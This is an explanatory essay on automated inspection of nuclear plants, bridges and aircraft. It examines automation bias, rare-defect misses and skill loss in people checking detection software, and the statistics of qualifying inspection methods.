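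In 2025 Vattenfall used software to screen all the data from an inspection at its Ringhals Unit 3 nuclear plant before analysts saw it. This account comes from the journal of the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), which developed the system with the Finnish company Trueflaw. The American Society for Nondestructive Testing reports that the Swedish Qualification Centre approved the method. According to Energy Central, the inspection was the first fully qualified one of its kind.

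The software marks regions that may contain a flaw, and analysts decide what they are. Czeszumska (2025) states in *Applying AI in the Nuclear Industry*, a presentation for EPRI, that final decisions still rest with the qualified inspector. This is true only for the marked regions, which made up about 3 percent of the data in field trials.

The time savings suggest that analysts may look only at the regions the software marks. Researchers working for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) estimated that an analyst needs about 90 minutes to review one penetration. Czeszumska puts the time with the software at 2 minutes. At the same rate, reviewing only the marked 3 percent would take 2.7 minutes. If that is what analysts do, the software is in effect passing the other 97 percent as sound without human review.

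Analysts at Ringhals could open the full data at any time, and at first they checked all of it because they did not trust the software. Within several days they were confident that it missed nothing, and in the next shutdown Vattenfall relied on it from the start. A few days is a short trial when flaws are this rare, because even a detector that misses half of them might not encounter any in that time.

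A related product has been tested independently, but on a different kind of weld. *Evaluation of Machine Learning Models for Automated Data Analysis in In-Service Nuclear* (Elen, Prowant and colleagues, 2025), a study for the NRC, ran Trueflaw's commercial tool on test welds that join two different metals. The tool found 92.5 percent of the flaws and missed three, but only 44 percent of the places it reported were real flaws. A newer version found every flaw but gave more false alarms, so the developers may have made it better at detecting flaws or only lowered its threshold for reporting them.

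The same researchers also showed that a detector can fail badly on unfamiliar material. They trained a neural network on saw cuts in a flat steel plate, then tested it on 480 ultrasonic images of a steel pipe with fatigue cracks. It classified every image as crack-free. Its accuracy was still 73 percent because 352 of the images showed no cracks, but it missed the cracks in the other 128.

### Which steps have machines taken over?

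| | Delta's airliners | A bridge inspected with ARIA | The Ringhals reactor lid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collecting data | Drone, after a technician starts it | Drone, under an inspector's direction | Ultrasonic probe, with a crew |
| Detecting | Technicians, from every photo | Software marks damage, inspector checks | Software screens, analysts check what it marks |
| Measuring | Technicians | Inspector, with help from the 3D model | Analysts |
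| Safety judgement | Technicians and inspectors | Inspectors and the bridge's owner | Analysts and the plant's owner |
| Acting on it | Airline | Bridge's owner | Plant's owner |
| If nobody reviews the data | The aircraft stays on the ground | Traffic continues | The reactor stays shut down |

Data collection is therefore more automated than the safety judgement in all three fields. *A survey of automation-enabled human-in-the-loop systems for infrastructure visual inspection* (Agnisarman, Lopes and colleagues, 2019) reviewed 53 publications and found that data from automated systems supplemented people's assessments. *Admittance-Based Surface Alignment for Human-in-the-Loop Robotic Visual Inspection* (Banerjee, Acton and Chen, 2026) likewise reports that in factory inspection, machines are increasingly good at searching and detecting, while people remain essential for classifying what the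 machines find and acting on it.

Software is further along at detecting flaws than at measuring them. EPRI is developing software to do both in the core shroud, a steel cylinder around a reactor's core. EPRI's *AI/ML for Core Shroud and Core Barrel UT Analysis* (2025) describes detection as "good", although the software still needs to get better at telling small flaws from the normal geometry of the part. It describes sizing as "promising", but EPRI had not yet quantified how well it worked. An owner needs a crack's size to calculate how long the part can safely stay in service, so software that finds a crack but can't size it leaves much of the work to people.

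The table's last row is a reason to worry more about bridges than about aircraft and reactors, which stay out of use until someone has reviewed the data. But that delay costs money, so analysts work under time pressure when a reactor's restart is waiting for their review. EPRI lists this pressure as one of the difficulties of their job.

### The case for more automation

Much inspection work is dangerous. Mechanics inspect the tops of aircraft from lifts and cranes and sometimes walk along the wings, according to *Autonomous Drone Assisted Aircraft Inspections* (Mighty, 2023), a thesis written at Boeing. Bridge inspectors may hang from cranes hundreds of feet above the ground. Technicians who check the welds of pressure vessels from the inside face heat, bad air and hard physical work, according to *Risk-based performance assessment from fully manual to human-robot teaming in pressurized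 tank* (Yang, Demichela and colleagues, 2024). In nuclear plants, radiation limits how long people can stay in some areas and keeps them out of others.

I find safety the strongest argument for automation, because a machine that finds as many defects as a person, and no more, still spares someone a risk. But keeping people out altogether is harder than this argument suggests. If a photograph shows a possible dent, someone may have to climb up to measure it and will certainly have to climb up to repair it. *iFAN Ecosystem* (Do, Meece and colleagues, 2026) reports that robots are not yet fully operational in standard work at nuclear plants.

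Advocates also want more frequent inspections. Agnisarman and colleagues write that owners inspect infrastructure less often because inspections are slow and expensive. A drone can photograph a bridge without closing a lane, and when storms grounded several of Delta's aircraft, the airline could inspect more of them at once with drones than by hand. The probe can reach the reactor lid only during a shutdown, so automation there shortens the shutdown but doesn't make inspections more frequent. Extra drone flights also produce more pictures, and Czeszumska lists the added monotonous analysis as a drawback of using drones.

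Finally, human inspectors are inconsistent. EPRI's Thiago Seuaciuc-Osorio says it matters whether analysts are at the start or the end of a shift, because nobody can concentrate for hours on data that almost never shows a flaw. Researchers have measured this inconsistency among bridge inspectors.

### Forty-nine inspectors, the same bridges

*Reliability of Visual Inspection for Highway Bridges* (Moore, Phares et al., 2001) reports an FHWA test in which 49 inspectors from state highway departments carried out the same ten tasks on the same set of bridges. Some tasks were routine inspections, in which the inspectors rated the deck, the structure that carries it and the supports from 0 (failed) to 9 (excellent).

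On average, each part received four or five different ratings from the inspectors. The researchers estimated that 95 percent of ratings would fall within two points of the average. For a part with an average rating of 5 ("fair"), that range extends from 3 ("serious") to 7 ("good"). Whether a part gets urgent repairs or none might therefore depend on who inspects it.

The close-up inspections went worse. Inspectors correctly identified cracks in fewer than 4 percent of the weld inspections. The researchers concluded that inspectors who rely on their eyes alone are unlikely to find the defects these more thorough inspections are meant to find.

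Later research found the same problem beyond that one set of bridges. Campbell, Connor and colleagues at Purdue University published a test in 2020 in which inspectors searched steel specimens for known fatigue cracks from close up. Their results again varied widely, and they missed many of the shorter cracks.

These results support some kinds of automation much better than others, though people often use them to argue for drones. The ratings differed partly because people disagreed about how bad the same rust was. Sharper pictures won't settle that disagreement, but they let a second person check the rating. Software with a fixed rule would at least give the same rating every time, even if the rule was wrong.

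The inspectors missed the weld cracks at arm's length, however, and a camera would have to show them from several metres away. The study is a good reason to check critical welds with a second method, such as ultrasound, but a weaker reason to replace visual inspection by a person with a camera.

### Obstacles that engineers can reduce

Poor light makes inspection harder for people as well as cameras. In the 2001 study, light intensity was one of the factors that correlated with the inspectors' results. The underside of a bridge may be nearly black against a bright sky, and polished aluminium reflects lamps into the lens. A drone in a hangar can switch on a light and take the picture again from another angle, so glare and shadow should become less of a problem. Low, slanting light can also make shallow dents easier to see.

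Drones also lose track of where they are. In the Minnesota transportation department's first bridge trials, in 2015, the drone depended on GPS, which made it hard to fly under the deck. The engineers chose a drone that could fly without GPS for the next trials. Underground mines have no GPS, and a collision involving the mine drone that Farrell and colleagues describe could, at worst, have caused a fire or an explosion. Its engineers tested the automatic return in a laboratory and a simulator.

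Navigation without GPS is improving quickly enough for companies to sell it. Exyn Technologies, whose systems build their own 3D maps as they move, planned a first demonstration at a US Air Force maintenance complex for October 2026, according to AVweb's *Autonomous Aircraft Inspection Test Planned At Warner Robins*. Exyn did not say which inspections the system would do.

Some surfaces could be photographed from another position but are hidden from the drone's flight path. Akinci warns that ARIA may miss small areas underneath a bridge or between its supports. An inspector who assumed the scan was complete would report no damage in those areas, even though they had not been inspected. Better flight paths and smaller drones can reduce these gaps. A 3D model can also show which surfaces the drone never photographed, so that the report lists them as uninspected instead of sound.

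Aircraft manufacturers have approved some handheld tools that measure dents to a known accuracy, and Donecle has combined one with its drone. Borota questions whether manufacturers would still accept the measurements, because a drone vibrates. That is also an engineering question, which tests can answer.

### Defects that no photograph shows

Better cameras or image recognition could not have prevented the 1967 collapse of the Silver Bridge in West Virginia, which killed 46 people. The crack that caused it was about 3 millimetres deep and lay inside a joint. Investigators concluded that nobody could have found it without taking the joint apart.

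Repairs can hide defects too. In 2002 a China Airlines Boeing 747 broke up over the Taiwan Strait, killing all 225 people on board. Taiwan's investigators traced the accident to a scrape on the tail in 1980. Mechanics had covered the damaged skin with a metal plate, which hid the fatigue cracks that grew underneath it for two decades from anyone inspecting the tail from outside.

In cases like these, the picture does not contain the information, so neither a person nor a program can extract it. Inspectors need a different physical signal. They tap concrete and listen for the hollow sound of a loose layer, and the Air Force uses ultrasound to look for structural problems below an aircraft's surface. Donecle is testing a drone that heats composite panels and films them with a thermal camera to find layers that have separated. A machine may be able to apply the second method too, so the need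 for one is not by itself a reason to keep a person.

Borota worries that a new sensor such as an infrared camera might show something inside a composite structure during an inspection meant to cover only the outside, and that the airline might then have to ground the aircraft. An airline can't reasonably ignore such a finding, but it can't use the limits for a visual inspection to judge how serious the finding is, so somebody has to decide whether the aircraft may fly in the meantime.

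Someone also has to suspect that a second test is needed, and people failed to do so at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, which had a reactor lid much like the one at Ringhals. Cooling water leaked through cracked penetrations and left a crust of boric acid on the lid. The crust hid the steel from visual inspection while the acid corroded it. In early 2002, ultrasonic tests found the cracks. When workers began repairs and cleared the crust, they found a hole through more than 6 inches of steel. Only a stainless steel lining less than half an inch thick held back the reactor's pressurised water.

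The plant's staff had already seen warning signs. Two years earlier they had found rust-coloured deposits on the lid, and they had been replacing air filters that kept clogging with rust and boric acid. In 2000 they cleaned off some of the deposits, left the rest, and restarted the reactor.

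## Do people catch the mistakes of the machines they check?

The staff at Davis-Besse had the evidence and restarted the reactor anyway. An inspector who checks software has a further problem, because the software has already given an answer, which is usually right. Owners keep these inspectors in the hope that they will notice when it is wrong. Since the 1940s, psychologists have tested whether people can do this, and the results are mostly discouraging.

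### What automation leaves for people to do

Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, wrote the classic account of the problem in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), which is mainly about people who run chemical plants and similar processes. She argued that designers often automate a plant because they consider its operators unreliable, then leave those operators the tasks that the designers could not work out how to automate. These tasks tend to be rare and difficult.

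Operators also get less practice at controlling the process by hand. An experienced operator can change a setting and bring the process smoothly to its new level, while a beginner overshoots and corrects, making the process swing back and forth. Because such skills fade without use, an expert who has spent months watching an automatic controller may perform like a beginner. The expert has to take over just when something has gone wrong, which requires more skill than usual.

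Bainbridge saw a second irony in asking operators to check a computer that was installed because it makes certain decisions better than they do. The operators can't redo the calculations in time, so they can only judge whether the result looks acceptable. If human judgement wasn't good enough to make the decisions, it is unclear why it should overrule the computer's.

Inspectors are in a somewhat easier position because they aren't steering anything and can usually examine a weld again. But they can get out of practice too, and they may have to check a detector that is better than they are. Bainbridge supported her case mostly with argument, so experiments are needed to measure how large these problems are.

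### Long watches

During the Second World War, the Royal Air Force wanted to know why radar operators missed submarines late in a shift. The psychologist Norman Mackworth had volunteers watch a pointer that moved around a blank dial in one-second steps. The pointer made a double step twelve times in each half-hour, and the volunteers had to press a key each time. They missed about 15 percent of the double steps in the first half-hour and more than a quarter in the rest of the two-hour session.

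Bainbridge concluded from such experiments that even a highly motivated person cannot watch effectively for more than about half an hour if very little happens. This goes further than Mackworth's results support, since his volunteers still caught nearly three-quarters of the signals at the end. But his test had 12 signals in half an hour, which is a lot compared with a reactor inspection.

She recommended alarms for this reason, though somebody then has to notice when an alarm stops working. Making operators keep a log doesn't solve this, because people can write down numbers without taking them in.

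Declining attention matters most for people on the loop, like the operator aboard a rail test car. A technician reviewing photographs can set her own pace and take breaks, but she still has to spot defects that rarely appear.

### Rare defects

Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, had people look for a tool among overlapping, semi-transparent pictures of other objects. People missed 7 percent of the targets when half of the displays contained one, and 30 percent when only 1 percent did, according to the summary in *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*.

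As targets become rarer, people demand stronger evidence before they answer "yes", and they may also give up the search sooner. They don't seem to become worse at telling a target from the background. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, report that earlier research consistently finds a change in response bias, with little change in sensitivity.

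Signal detection theory shows why it is tempting to report fewer cracks when cracks are rare. Suppose an inspector misses 7 percent of cracks and raises false alarms on 7 percent of pictures without them. She then becomes stricter about what she reports, until she misses 30 percent of cracks. If her ability to tell the two kinds of picture apart (d') stays the same, her false alarm rate falls below 1 percent. In 1,000 pictures, 10 of them with cracks, her total errors drop from about 70 to about 10. This is sensible if a miss is no worse than a false alarm, but she now misses three cracks on average instead of fewer than one.

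Some of the laboratory misses may be slips of the hand. People who have pressed "no" fifty times in a row may press it again before they can stop themselves, and they can often correct the mistake if the experimenter lets them.

Haste of this kind is less likely to explain what Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe found among breast radiologists in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* (2013). Over nine months, they added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to the normal workload of a hospital's screening service, slowly enough that cancer stayed rare. Six radiologists later read all 100 in a session where half the cases were cancers. They missed 12 percent of the cancers, while the service had missed 30 percent of them in its normal work. The radiologists knew the later session was a test, which may have made them more careful, so the rarity of cancer in normal screening may not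 explain the whole difference.

Even where defects are common, some types are rare. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a game in which players search luggage for 78 kinds of forbidden item. They spotted 92 percent of the items that appeared more than 1 percent of the time, but only 27 percent of those that appeared less than 0.15 percent. An inspector who reports worn ties every day might overlook the first separated culvert in years.

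Software changes how common defects are in the pictures a person reviews. In the bridge example, about 1 in 22 of the marked pictures shows a crack, which should make it easier to stay alert. Only about 1 in 20,000 of the cleared pictures does, so anyone checking those for cracks the detector missed is looking for something far rarer than the tools in the 2005 experiment.

Feedback may make the effect stronger. Caruso and colleagues describe several experiments in which people became stricter only when told after each answer whether it was right. When targets are rare, nearly all of this feedback confirms that nothing was there. Inspectors might be less affected because they seldom find out at once what they missed, although screening radiologists don't either, and they still missed more cancers in their normal work.

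### Following a wrong answer

Researchers can measure automation bias by deliberately giving people wrong output. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on a standard scale of how suspicious they looked. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating that the radiologists believed was from an AI system. The first 10 suggestions were correct, but the researchers had made 12 of the next 40 wrong.

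| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong | Correct overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 80% | 20% | 62% |
| Moderately experienced | 81% | 25% | 64% |
| Very experienced | 82% | 46% | 71% |

The last column is a rough average of the first two results, weighted by the 28 right and 12 wrong suggestions. The supposed AI was right 70 percent of the time, so the inexperienced radiologists would have scored higher by copying every suggestion. They followed most of the bad advice and rejected some of the good advice.

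The experiment compared right suggestions with wrong ones, so the gap between the first two columns combines the benefit of the right ones with the harm of the wrong ones. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* separates the two by having nine readers assess 20 brain scans both with and without AI. On some scans, the AI marked a harmless feature as a possible aneurysm, a dangerous bulge in an artery. Inexperienced readers called these scans unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without AI, but in only 7 of 30 with it. Very experienced readers called them unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings both with and without AI.

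Experience fully protected readers in the brain-scan study but only partly in the mammogram experiment. Thirty readings per group are too few to be conclusive. The errors also differed. Every misleading mark on the brain scans was a false alarm, which an expert can examine and dismiss.

A radiologist who changes her mind after seeing the software's answer is not necessarily biased. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, trainee radiologists said they changed their ratings sometimes because the AI had flagged something they had overlooked, and sometimes because they trusted it more than themselves. When only their confidence changed, the main reason was trust in the AI, so some became surer of an answer without having seen anything new.

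*Augmentation or erosion?* notes that the mammogram experiment used a simulated product with a high error rate, so its figures don't apply directly to clinical practice. A real detector should be wrong less often than 12 times in 40. The people checking it would then have fewer errors to catch, but they might also try less hard to catch them. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) cites a 2022 experiment by Fabrizio Dell'Acqua in which recruiters assessed job applications with AI. Those with the better AI read the applications less carefully and did worse than those whose AI was deliberately imperfect.

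### Losing practice

Some of the most direct evidence on skill loss comes from colonoscopy. In 2025, Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues published a study of 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to highlight possible growths in the bowel. They compared 1,443 examinations done without AI, from the three months before its introduction and the three months after. The share of patients in whom the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, fell from 28 percent to 22 percent.

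The researchers didn't assign patients at random, so the two groups may have differed in ways that affected the result. Three months is also a short time for experienced doctors to lose a skill. They may instead have searched less hard because they had grown used to waiting for the software's marks, though the result would be the same for a patient examined without AI.

Different skills may fade at different rates. In 2014, Stephen Casner and colleagues tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator with much of the automation switched off. Most could still control the aircraft well, but they had more trouble with mental tasks, such as keeping track of their position and recognising a failed instrument. Reading an ultrasonic echo is closer to these tasks than to handling the controls, so inspectors who rely on automation may lose the skill in a similar way.

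Bainbridge expected the worst effects to come a generation later, because the first people to supervise an automated plant had run it by hand, and their successors would never acquire the skills the system depended on. The analysts who now check the software at Ringhals come from a trade in which people used to read every scan in full. Their successors may learn the job mainly from the roughly 3 percent of the data that the software marks.

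### How far does this apply to inspection?

Much less evidence comes from non-destructive testing itself. For her doctorate at Germany's Federal Institute for Materials Research and Testing, Marija Bertovic studied the risks of mechanised testing, in which equipment scans a component and a person evaluates the data. In one experiment, she gave people an automated aid for finding and sizing defects. She found signs that people relied on the aid too much, and also that they failed to use it when they should have.

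Automation bias leaves a machine's errors in place. The second problem is that reviewers who distrust a good detector can add errors of their own. The data editors in the US track test, for example, could delete correct alerts as well as false ones.

Even within medicine, the results may not carry over from one method to another. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* notes that the controlled experiments on automation bias used mammograms, chest X-rays and tissue samples. No comparable experiment has given people wrong AI suggestions during a live ultrasound scan. It is therefore even less certain that the results apply to ultrasonic tests of a rail or a reactor lid.

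The direction of the effects probably does carry over to inspection. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* lists airport screeners and drivers as well as radiologists among the people who miss more targets when targets are rare. Inspectors also look for faint and unusual signs in large amounts of normal data. The analysts at Ringhals came to trust their software after it had worked well for a few days, and the radiologists in the mammogram experiment similarly saw ten correct suggestions before the first wrong one.

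The size of the effects is much less certain. An inspector may have a written limit and a second test to check the software's answer against, and both should make a wrong answer easier to reject. An inspector who has only the image the software misread is in much the same position as the radiologists.

### Is a person with a machine better than either alone?

An owner cares more about the combined result of the software and the reviewer than about any one weakness in either. A reviewer who misses many of the software's errors may still improve the result if she removes more errors than she introduces.

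Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment had measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. To compare different tasks, the researchers used Hedges' g:

g = (average score of the team − average score of the baseline) / spread of individual scores

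The full formula includes a correction for small samples. By convention, a g of 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium. The teams did better than people working alone, with a g of 0.64, but worse than the person or the AI, whichever was better in the experiment, with a g of −0.23.

| Experiments included | Team compared with the better of the two (g) |
|---|---|
| All | −0.23 |
| Choosing among fixed options | −0.27 |
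| Creating something, such as a text or picture | +0.19, not reliably different from zero |
| The person was better alone | +0.46 |
| The AI was better alone | −0.54 |

One experiment they discuss illustrates the last two rows of the table. It gave people the same kind of AI help with different tasks. On fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55 percent of the time, the AI alone 73 percent, and the two together 69 percent. On pictures of birds, people alone were right 81 percent of the time, the AI alone 73 percent, and the two together 90 percent.

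If the person's and the AI's errors were unrelated, a team that always picked the right answer when either had it would score about 88 percent on the hotel reviews and 95 percent on the birds. The bird teams came close to that score, but the hotel teams did worse than the AI alone. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI, which fits these results, but they did not test it.

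Most inspection decisions are choices among fixed options, such as "crack" or "no crack", which is the kind of task where teams of people and machines lost accuracy. If the pattern holds for inspection, a reviewer helps a weak detector most and may make a strong one worse. An owner should measure the accuracy of the detector alone, the inspector alone and the two together before assuming that review helps.

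The results varied enormously, so the average does not show what would happen in any particular inspection. *Confirmation bias* (2025) notes that the meta-analysis found no overall effect in the studies from 2022 and 2023. The comparison is also slightly unfair to the teams, because when two scores are close, choosing the higher one afterwards favours whichever had good luck in that experiment.

Requiring a team to outperform both the person and the machine working alone is a very demanding standard. Gaube and colleagues also count oversight as effective if people take over when the system fails, or if they detect its errors. A reviewer might slightly lower average accuracy and still prevent a disaster when the detector fails on something new, as the neural network did when it classified every image of a cracked pipe as sound. An average over familiar cases would barely reflect that benefit.

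People may not catch the mistakes of the AI they check. *Confirmation bias* cites a 2021 study by Liu and colleagues that used examples unlike those the AI had learned from. On all three tasks, people with AI did no better than the AI alone. This weakens the usual argument for a human reviewer, though an inspector who has handled cracked pipes for years may do better than volunteers doing an unfamiliar task.

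*AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), by the same researchers, tested their earlier conclusion on newer systems. It covered only generative AI, such as chatbots, and used AI agents to find the papers and extract the numbers. Across 420 papers, almost none of them in the earlier analysis, people working with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than whichever of the two did better alone (g = −0.35). The second figure is based on 171 results and shrinks to −0.20 without the experiments that differed most from the rest.

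This is not an independent test, and errors by the AI agents could have affected it. The researchers themselves checked only a sample of 30 papers at each step. Still, a similar result from different studies of a different technology makes it less likely that the first result was a fluke.

Dividing the work may help. In the newer analysis, teams did better when the person and the AI handled different parts of a task. The older one included only three such experiments, with similar but inconclusive results. Vaccaro and colleagues treat this as an idea to test in further experiments, because the studies that divided the work may have differed in other ways too.

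### Six people and a crack-detecting robot

Kim, Ruan and colleagues (2025) studied a task closer to inspection in *An Exploratory Study on Crack Detection in Concrete through Human-Robot Collaboration*. Six people each drove a small wheeled robot around an enclosure and counted cracks through its camera. Printed pictures fixed to the barriers, some showing cracks, stood in for concrete. Each person had three minutes with the plain video and three minutes with software that drew green boxes around suspected cracks. Half used the software first, and the researchers moved the pictures between trials.

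Average accuracy rose from 60 to 90 percent. All six people improved, which had a 1 in 64 chance of happening by luck if each person was equally likely to do better or worse. They rated the mental demand at 3.2 out of 10 with the software and 7.8 without it. Their frustration hardly changed, because false alarms and a slight delay in the display distracted them from driving.

The experiment suggests that software can help a busy person count cracks, but it doesn't show that the person improved on the software's count, because Kim and colleagues did not measure how many cracks the software would have found alone. The software's score of 81.6 percent on test images combines several kinds of error, so it isn't comparable with the 90 percent. The participants also reported only a total, so someone who missed one crack and counted one false alarm would have given the right answer.

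Cracks were also common, the session was short and nobody deliberately made the software fail, so the experiment lacked most of the conditions under which people check machines badly. The researchers call it a pilot and say it is too small to support conclusions about safety in operation.

### Are poor interfaces and training to blame?

One objection is that this evidence shows the faults of badly designed systems, not of human checking itself. Bainbridge would partly agree. She wanted automatic systems to fail obviously, and computers to make decisions by methods and at a speed that the operator could follow. If people miss mistakes because the screen doesn't show what they need, a better screen should help.

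The most encouraging evidence concerns confidence scores. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) reports an experiment with several AI systems that were all 66 percent accurate but differed in how well their confidence separated right answers from wrong ones. The measure was the chance that a system was more confident in a randomly chosen right answer than in a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 means the confidence score is useless and 1 means it separates them perfectly. For each rise of 0.1, the team of a person and an AI system gained about 2 percentage points relative to its better member, and the odds that it would beat both members rose by about half.

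This may explain why displaying confidence made no reliable difference in the 2024 meta-analysis. A confidence score helps the reviewer only if it is low when the answer is wrong. If a detector reports the same confidence for every result, displaying it gives the inspector no new information.

The evidence on AI explanations is mixed. Explanations made no reliable difference in the 2024 meta-analysis. In the 2026 one, people improved more over working alone when the AI explained its answers, but that finding is exploratory and doesn't show that explanations helped people reject wrong answers. A convincing explanation can also make a wrong answer more persuasive.

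Warnings and training have not reliably stopped people from following wrong AI advice. According to *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting*, clinicians reading chest X-rays followed such advice even after they had learned that the system was unreliable. In a 2025 trial in Pakistan, Ihsan Ayyub Qazi and colleagues tested 44 doctors who had all received 20 hours of AI training. Half of them saw chatbot advice with errors planted in three of six cases, and they scored about 73 percent. The others saw advice with no planted errors and scored about 85 percent. The training did not remove the problem, but it may have reduced it, since the trial had no untrained group for comparison.

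People's tendency to miss rare targets has proved just as hard to correct. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that Wolfe's group tried seven remedies, including slower answers and two people searching together. Only short bursts of frequent targets with feedback, inserted between the normal stretches, raised detection. They also raised false alarms, as one would expect if they changed response bias but not sensitivity. Planting test defects among an inspector's real work uses a similar idea. False feedback that exaggerates people's misses can also make them readier to report a target, but an employer who lied to inspectors about their results would soon lose their trust.

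Some designs meant to make people check a machine's work can also lead them to check it less carefully. AI agents, programs that carry out tasks in many steps, often stop to ask their users for permission. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) describes "approval fatigue", in which people who approve one request after another stop paying attention to what they approve. It also cites research on experienced programmers who assume that code is correct if it passes its automatic tests. It is a position paper that relies partly on people's own accounts, so it can't show how often this happens. But a bridge inspector who is short of time has the same reason to approve results without looking at them.

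The objection is therefore partly right. Better information improves checking, and dividing the work may also help, but explanations, warnings and training have not reliably made people good at catching a machine's errors.

Lost practice may be easier to restore. Bainbridge suggested letting operators control the plant by hand for a short time in each shift, or giving them a simulator if that was impossible. Analysts at a plant like Ringhals could read a few openings in full without the software. At about 90 minutes each, three openings would take four and a half hours, while all 70 or so would take more than 100 hours. We can't tell from the colonoscopy study whether three would be enough to keep the skill.

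## How much evidence would justify removing the inspector?

Removing the inspector would take far more evidence than the few days' worth that satisfied the analysts at Ringhals, even if people often miss a detector's mistakes and an owner questions paying them to check it. Engineers can calculate how much evidence is needed using the methods by which they qualify inspections.

### Testing a method on known flaws

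Qualifying an inspection method means formally showing that it is good enough for its job. Usually, inspectors first test a mix of sound metal specimens and specimens with cracks of known size and position, without knowing which are which. Each crack counts as a hit or a miss. The US Defense Department's handbook, *MIL-HDBK-1823A* (2009), recommends at least 60 flawed places for a hit-or-miss test, and three times as many sound ones to measure false alarms. It also recommends choosing inspectors at random from everyone who might do the job, because the best inspector's results reveal little about the others.

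Large cracks are generally easier to find than small ones, so a single detection rate would depend on which cracks the engineers happened to make. They therefore fit a curve for the probability of detection (POD) at each crack size a, commonly

POD(a) = 1 / (1 + e^−(b₀ + b₁ ln a))

The test results determine b₀ and b₁, and a larger b₁ makes the curve steeper. Engineers call the crack size at which the curve reaches 90 percent a90. If a method finds half of all cracks 1.5 millimetres deep and b₁ is 4, a90 is 1.5 × 9^(1/4), or about 2.6 millimetres.

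Another set of 60 cracks would give a slightly different curve, so engineers add a margin for this variation. They use the upper 95 percent confidence bound on a90, called a90/95, which might be 3.2 millimetres in this example. If they repeated the study many times, the bound would exceed the true a90 in about 95 percent of the repetitions. Designers can then assume that a crack of this size has escaped inspection, and calculate how long it would take to become dangerous. The method may still miss up to a tenth of the cracks of that size, and a few larger ones.

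### Twenty-nine hits in a row

A cheaper test is enough if only one crack size matters. ASTM's *Quantifying Probability of Detection (POD) Using the Binomial Distribution* describes an aerospace test in which an inspector must find 29 cracks of that size out of 29. The number depends on how easily an inspector who isn't good enough could pass by luck. If she really finds 90 percent of such cracks, her chance of finding 29 in a row is

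0.9^29 ≈ 0.047

or 4.7 percent. With a lower detection rate, her chance would be smaller still. If she passes, her employer can therefore claim with 95 percent confidence that she finds at least 90 percent of these cracks. With 28 cracks the chance would be 5.2 percent, just over the limit.

Even a good inspector who finds 95 percent of the cracks passes the test only 23 percent of the time. ASTM also describes a second chance, in which an inspector who misses one crack may try 17 more and passes if she finds them all. Finding 45 of 46 cracks would meet the 95 percent confidence standard if the test had included 46 from the start. But offering the extra cracks only to inspectors who need them gives an inspector who finds only 90 percent of cracks a higher overall chance of passing, about 7 percent, so the real confidence is closer to 93 percent.

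### Why the last check needs more evidence

A check that misses one crack in ten is easier to accept for an aircraft or a reactor if other checks follow it. If three checks each miss one crack in ten and their misses are unrelated, one crack in 1,000 gets past all three. Testing each check on 29 cracks takes 87 cracks in all.

An owner who wants a single system to do as well, with nobody checking it afterwards, must show that it misses fewer than 1 in 1,000 by itself. The reasoning is the same as before, but the test now needs n hits in a row, where

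0.999^n ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.999 ≈ 2,995

A handy approximation is 3 divided by the permitted miss rate.

| Miss rate to rule out | Hits in a row needed | Items to inspect if 1 in 1,000 is defective |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 29 | 29,000 |
| 1 in 20 | 59 | 59,000 |
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 299,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | About 3 million |

A single miss raises the last requirement from about 3,000 defects to about 4,700. The system also has to be much better than the standard to have a good chance of passing. A system that misses 1 defect in 5,000 on average will still fail the 3,000-defect test 45 percent of the time.

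The last column assumes that the defects come from ordinary inspections. Someone must then check whether each of the 3 million items is really defective. At two minutes an item, this would take one person 100,000 hours, or about 60 working years, and that person would miss some defects too. The alternative is to make 3,000 flawed specimens, but *Model-Assisted Probability of Detection Studies for Image-Based Human Inspection* (Xia, Meeker and colleagues, 2026) describes even several hundred flaws as costly.

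If a failure would do less harm, a more lenient row of the table may be enough. The owner should choose the row before the trial, when nobody yet knows which one the software can pass.

### What breaks the calculation

The calculation assumes that each defect is a new, independent case and that conditions in service match those in the test.

Thirty pictures of one crack are not 30 independent cases. If there are m pictures of each crack, and results for pictures of the same crack have a correlation of r, then n pictures are worth about

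n / (1 + (m − 1)r)

independent ones. With 30 pictures of each of 100 cracks and a correlation of 0.5, 3,000 pictures are worth only about 194. A perfect score would then rule out a miss rate above 1.6 percent, not 0.1 percent.

Artificial flaws may also be unlike real ones. In an extreme case, the neural network trained on saw cuts missed all 128 cracks in the pipe images. Real cracks differ from each other too. Xia and colleagues simulated X-ray images of a weld with 105 cracks and had five inspectors examine the images twice. The inspectors' results differed appreciably, but differences between the cracks mattered more. A very narrow crack that is easy to see can become invisible if it is turned a few degrees relative to the X-ray beam. Detecting three thousand cracks aligned with the beam would therefore provide no evidence about how reliably cracks at other angles would be detected.

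Changing the material can have a similar effect, and Xia and colleagues note that a new alloy often requires a new study. Lighting affects how people and software judge photographs, so test results from a bright hangar may not apply to the underside of a bridge.

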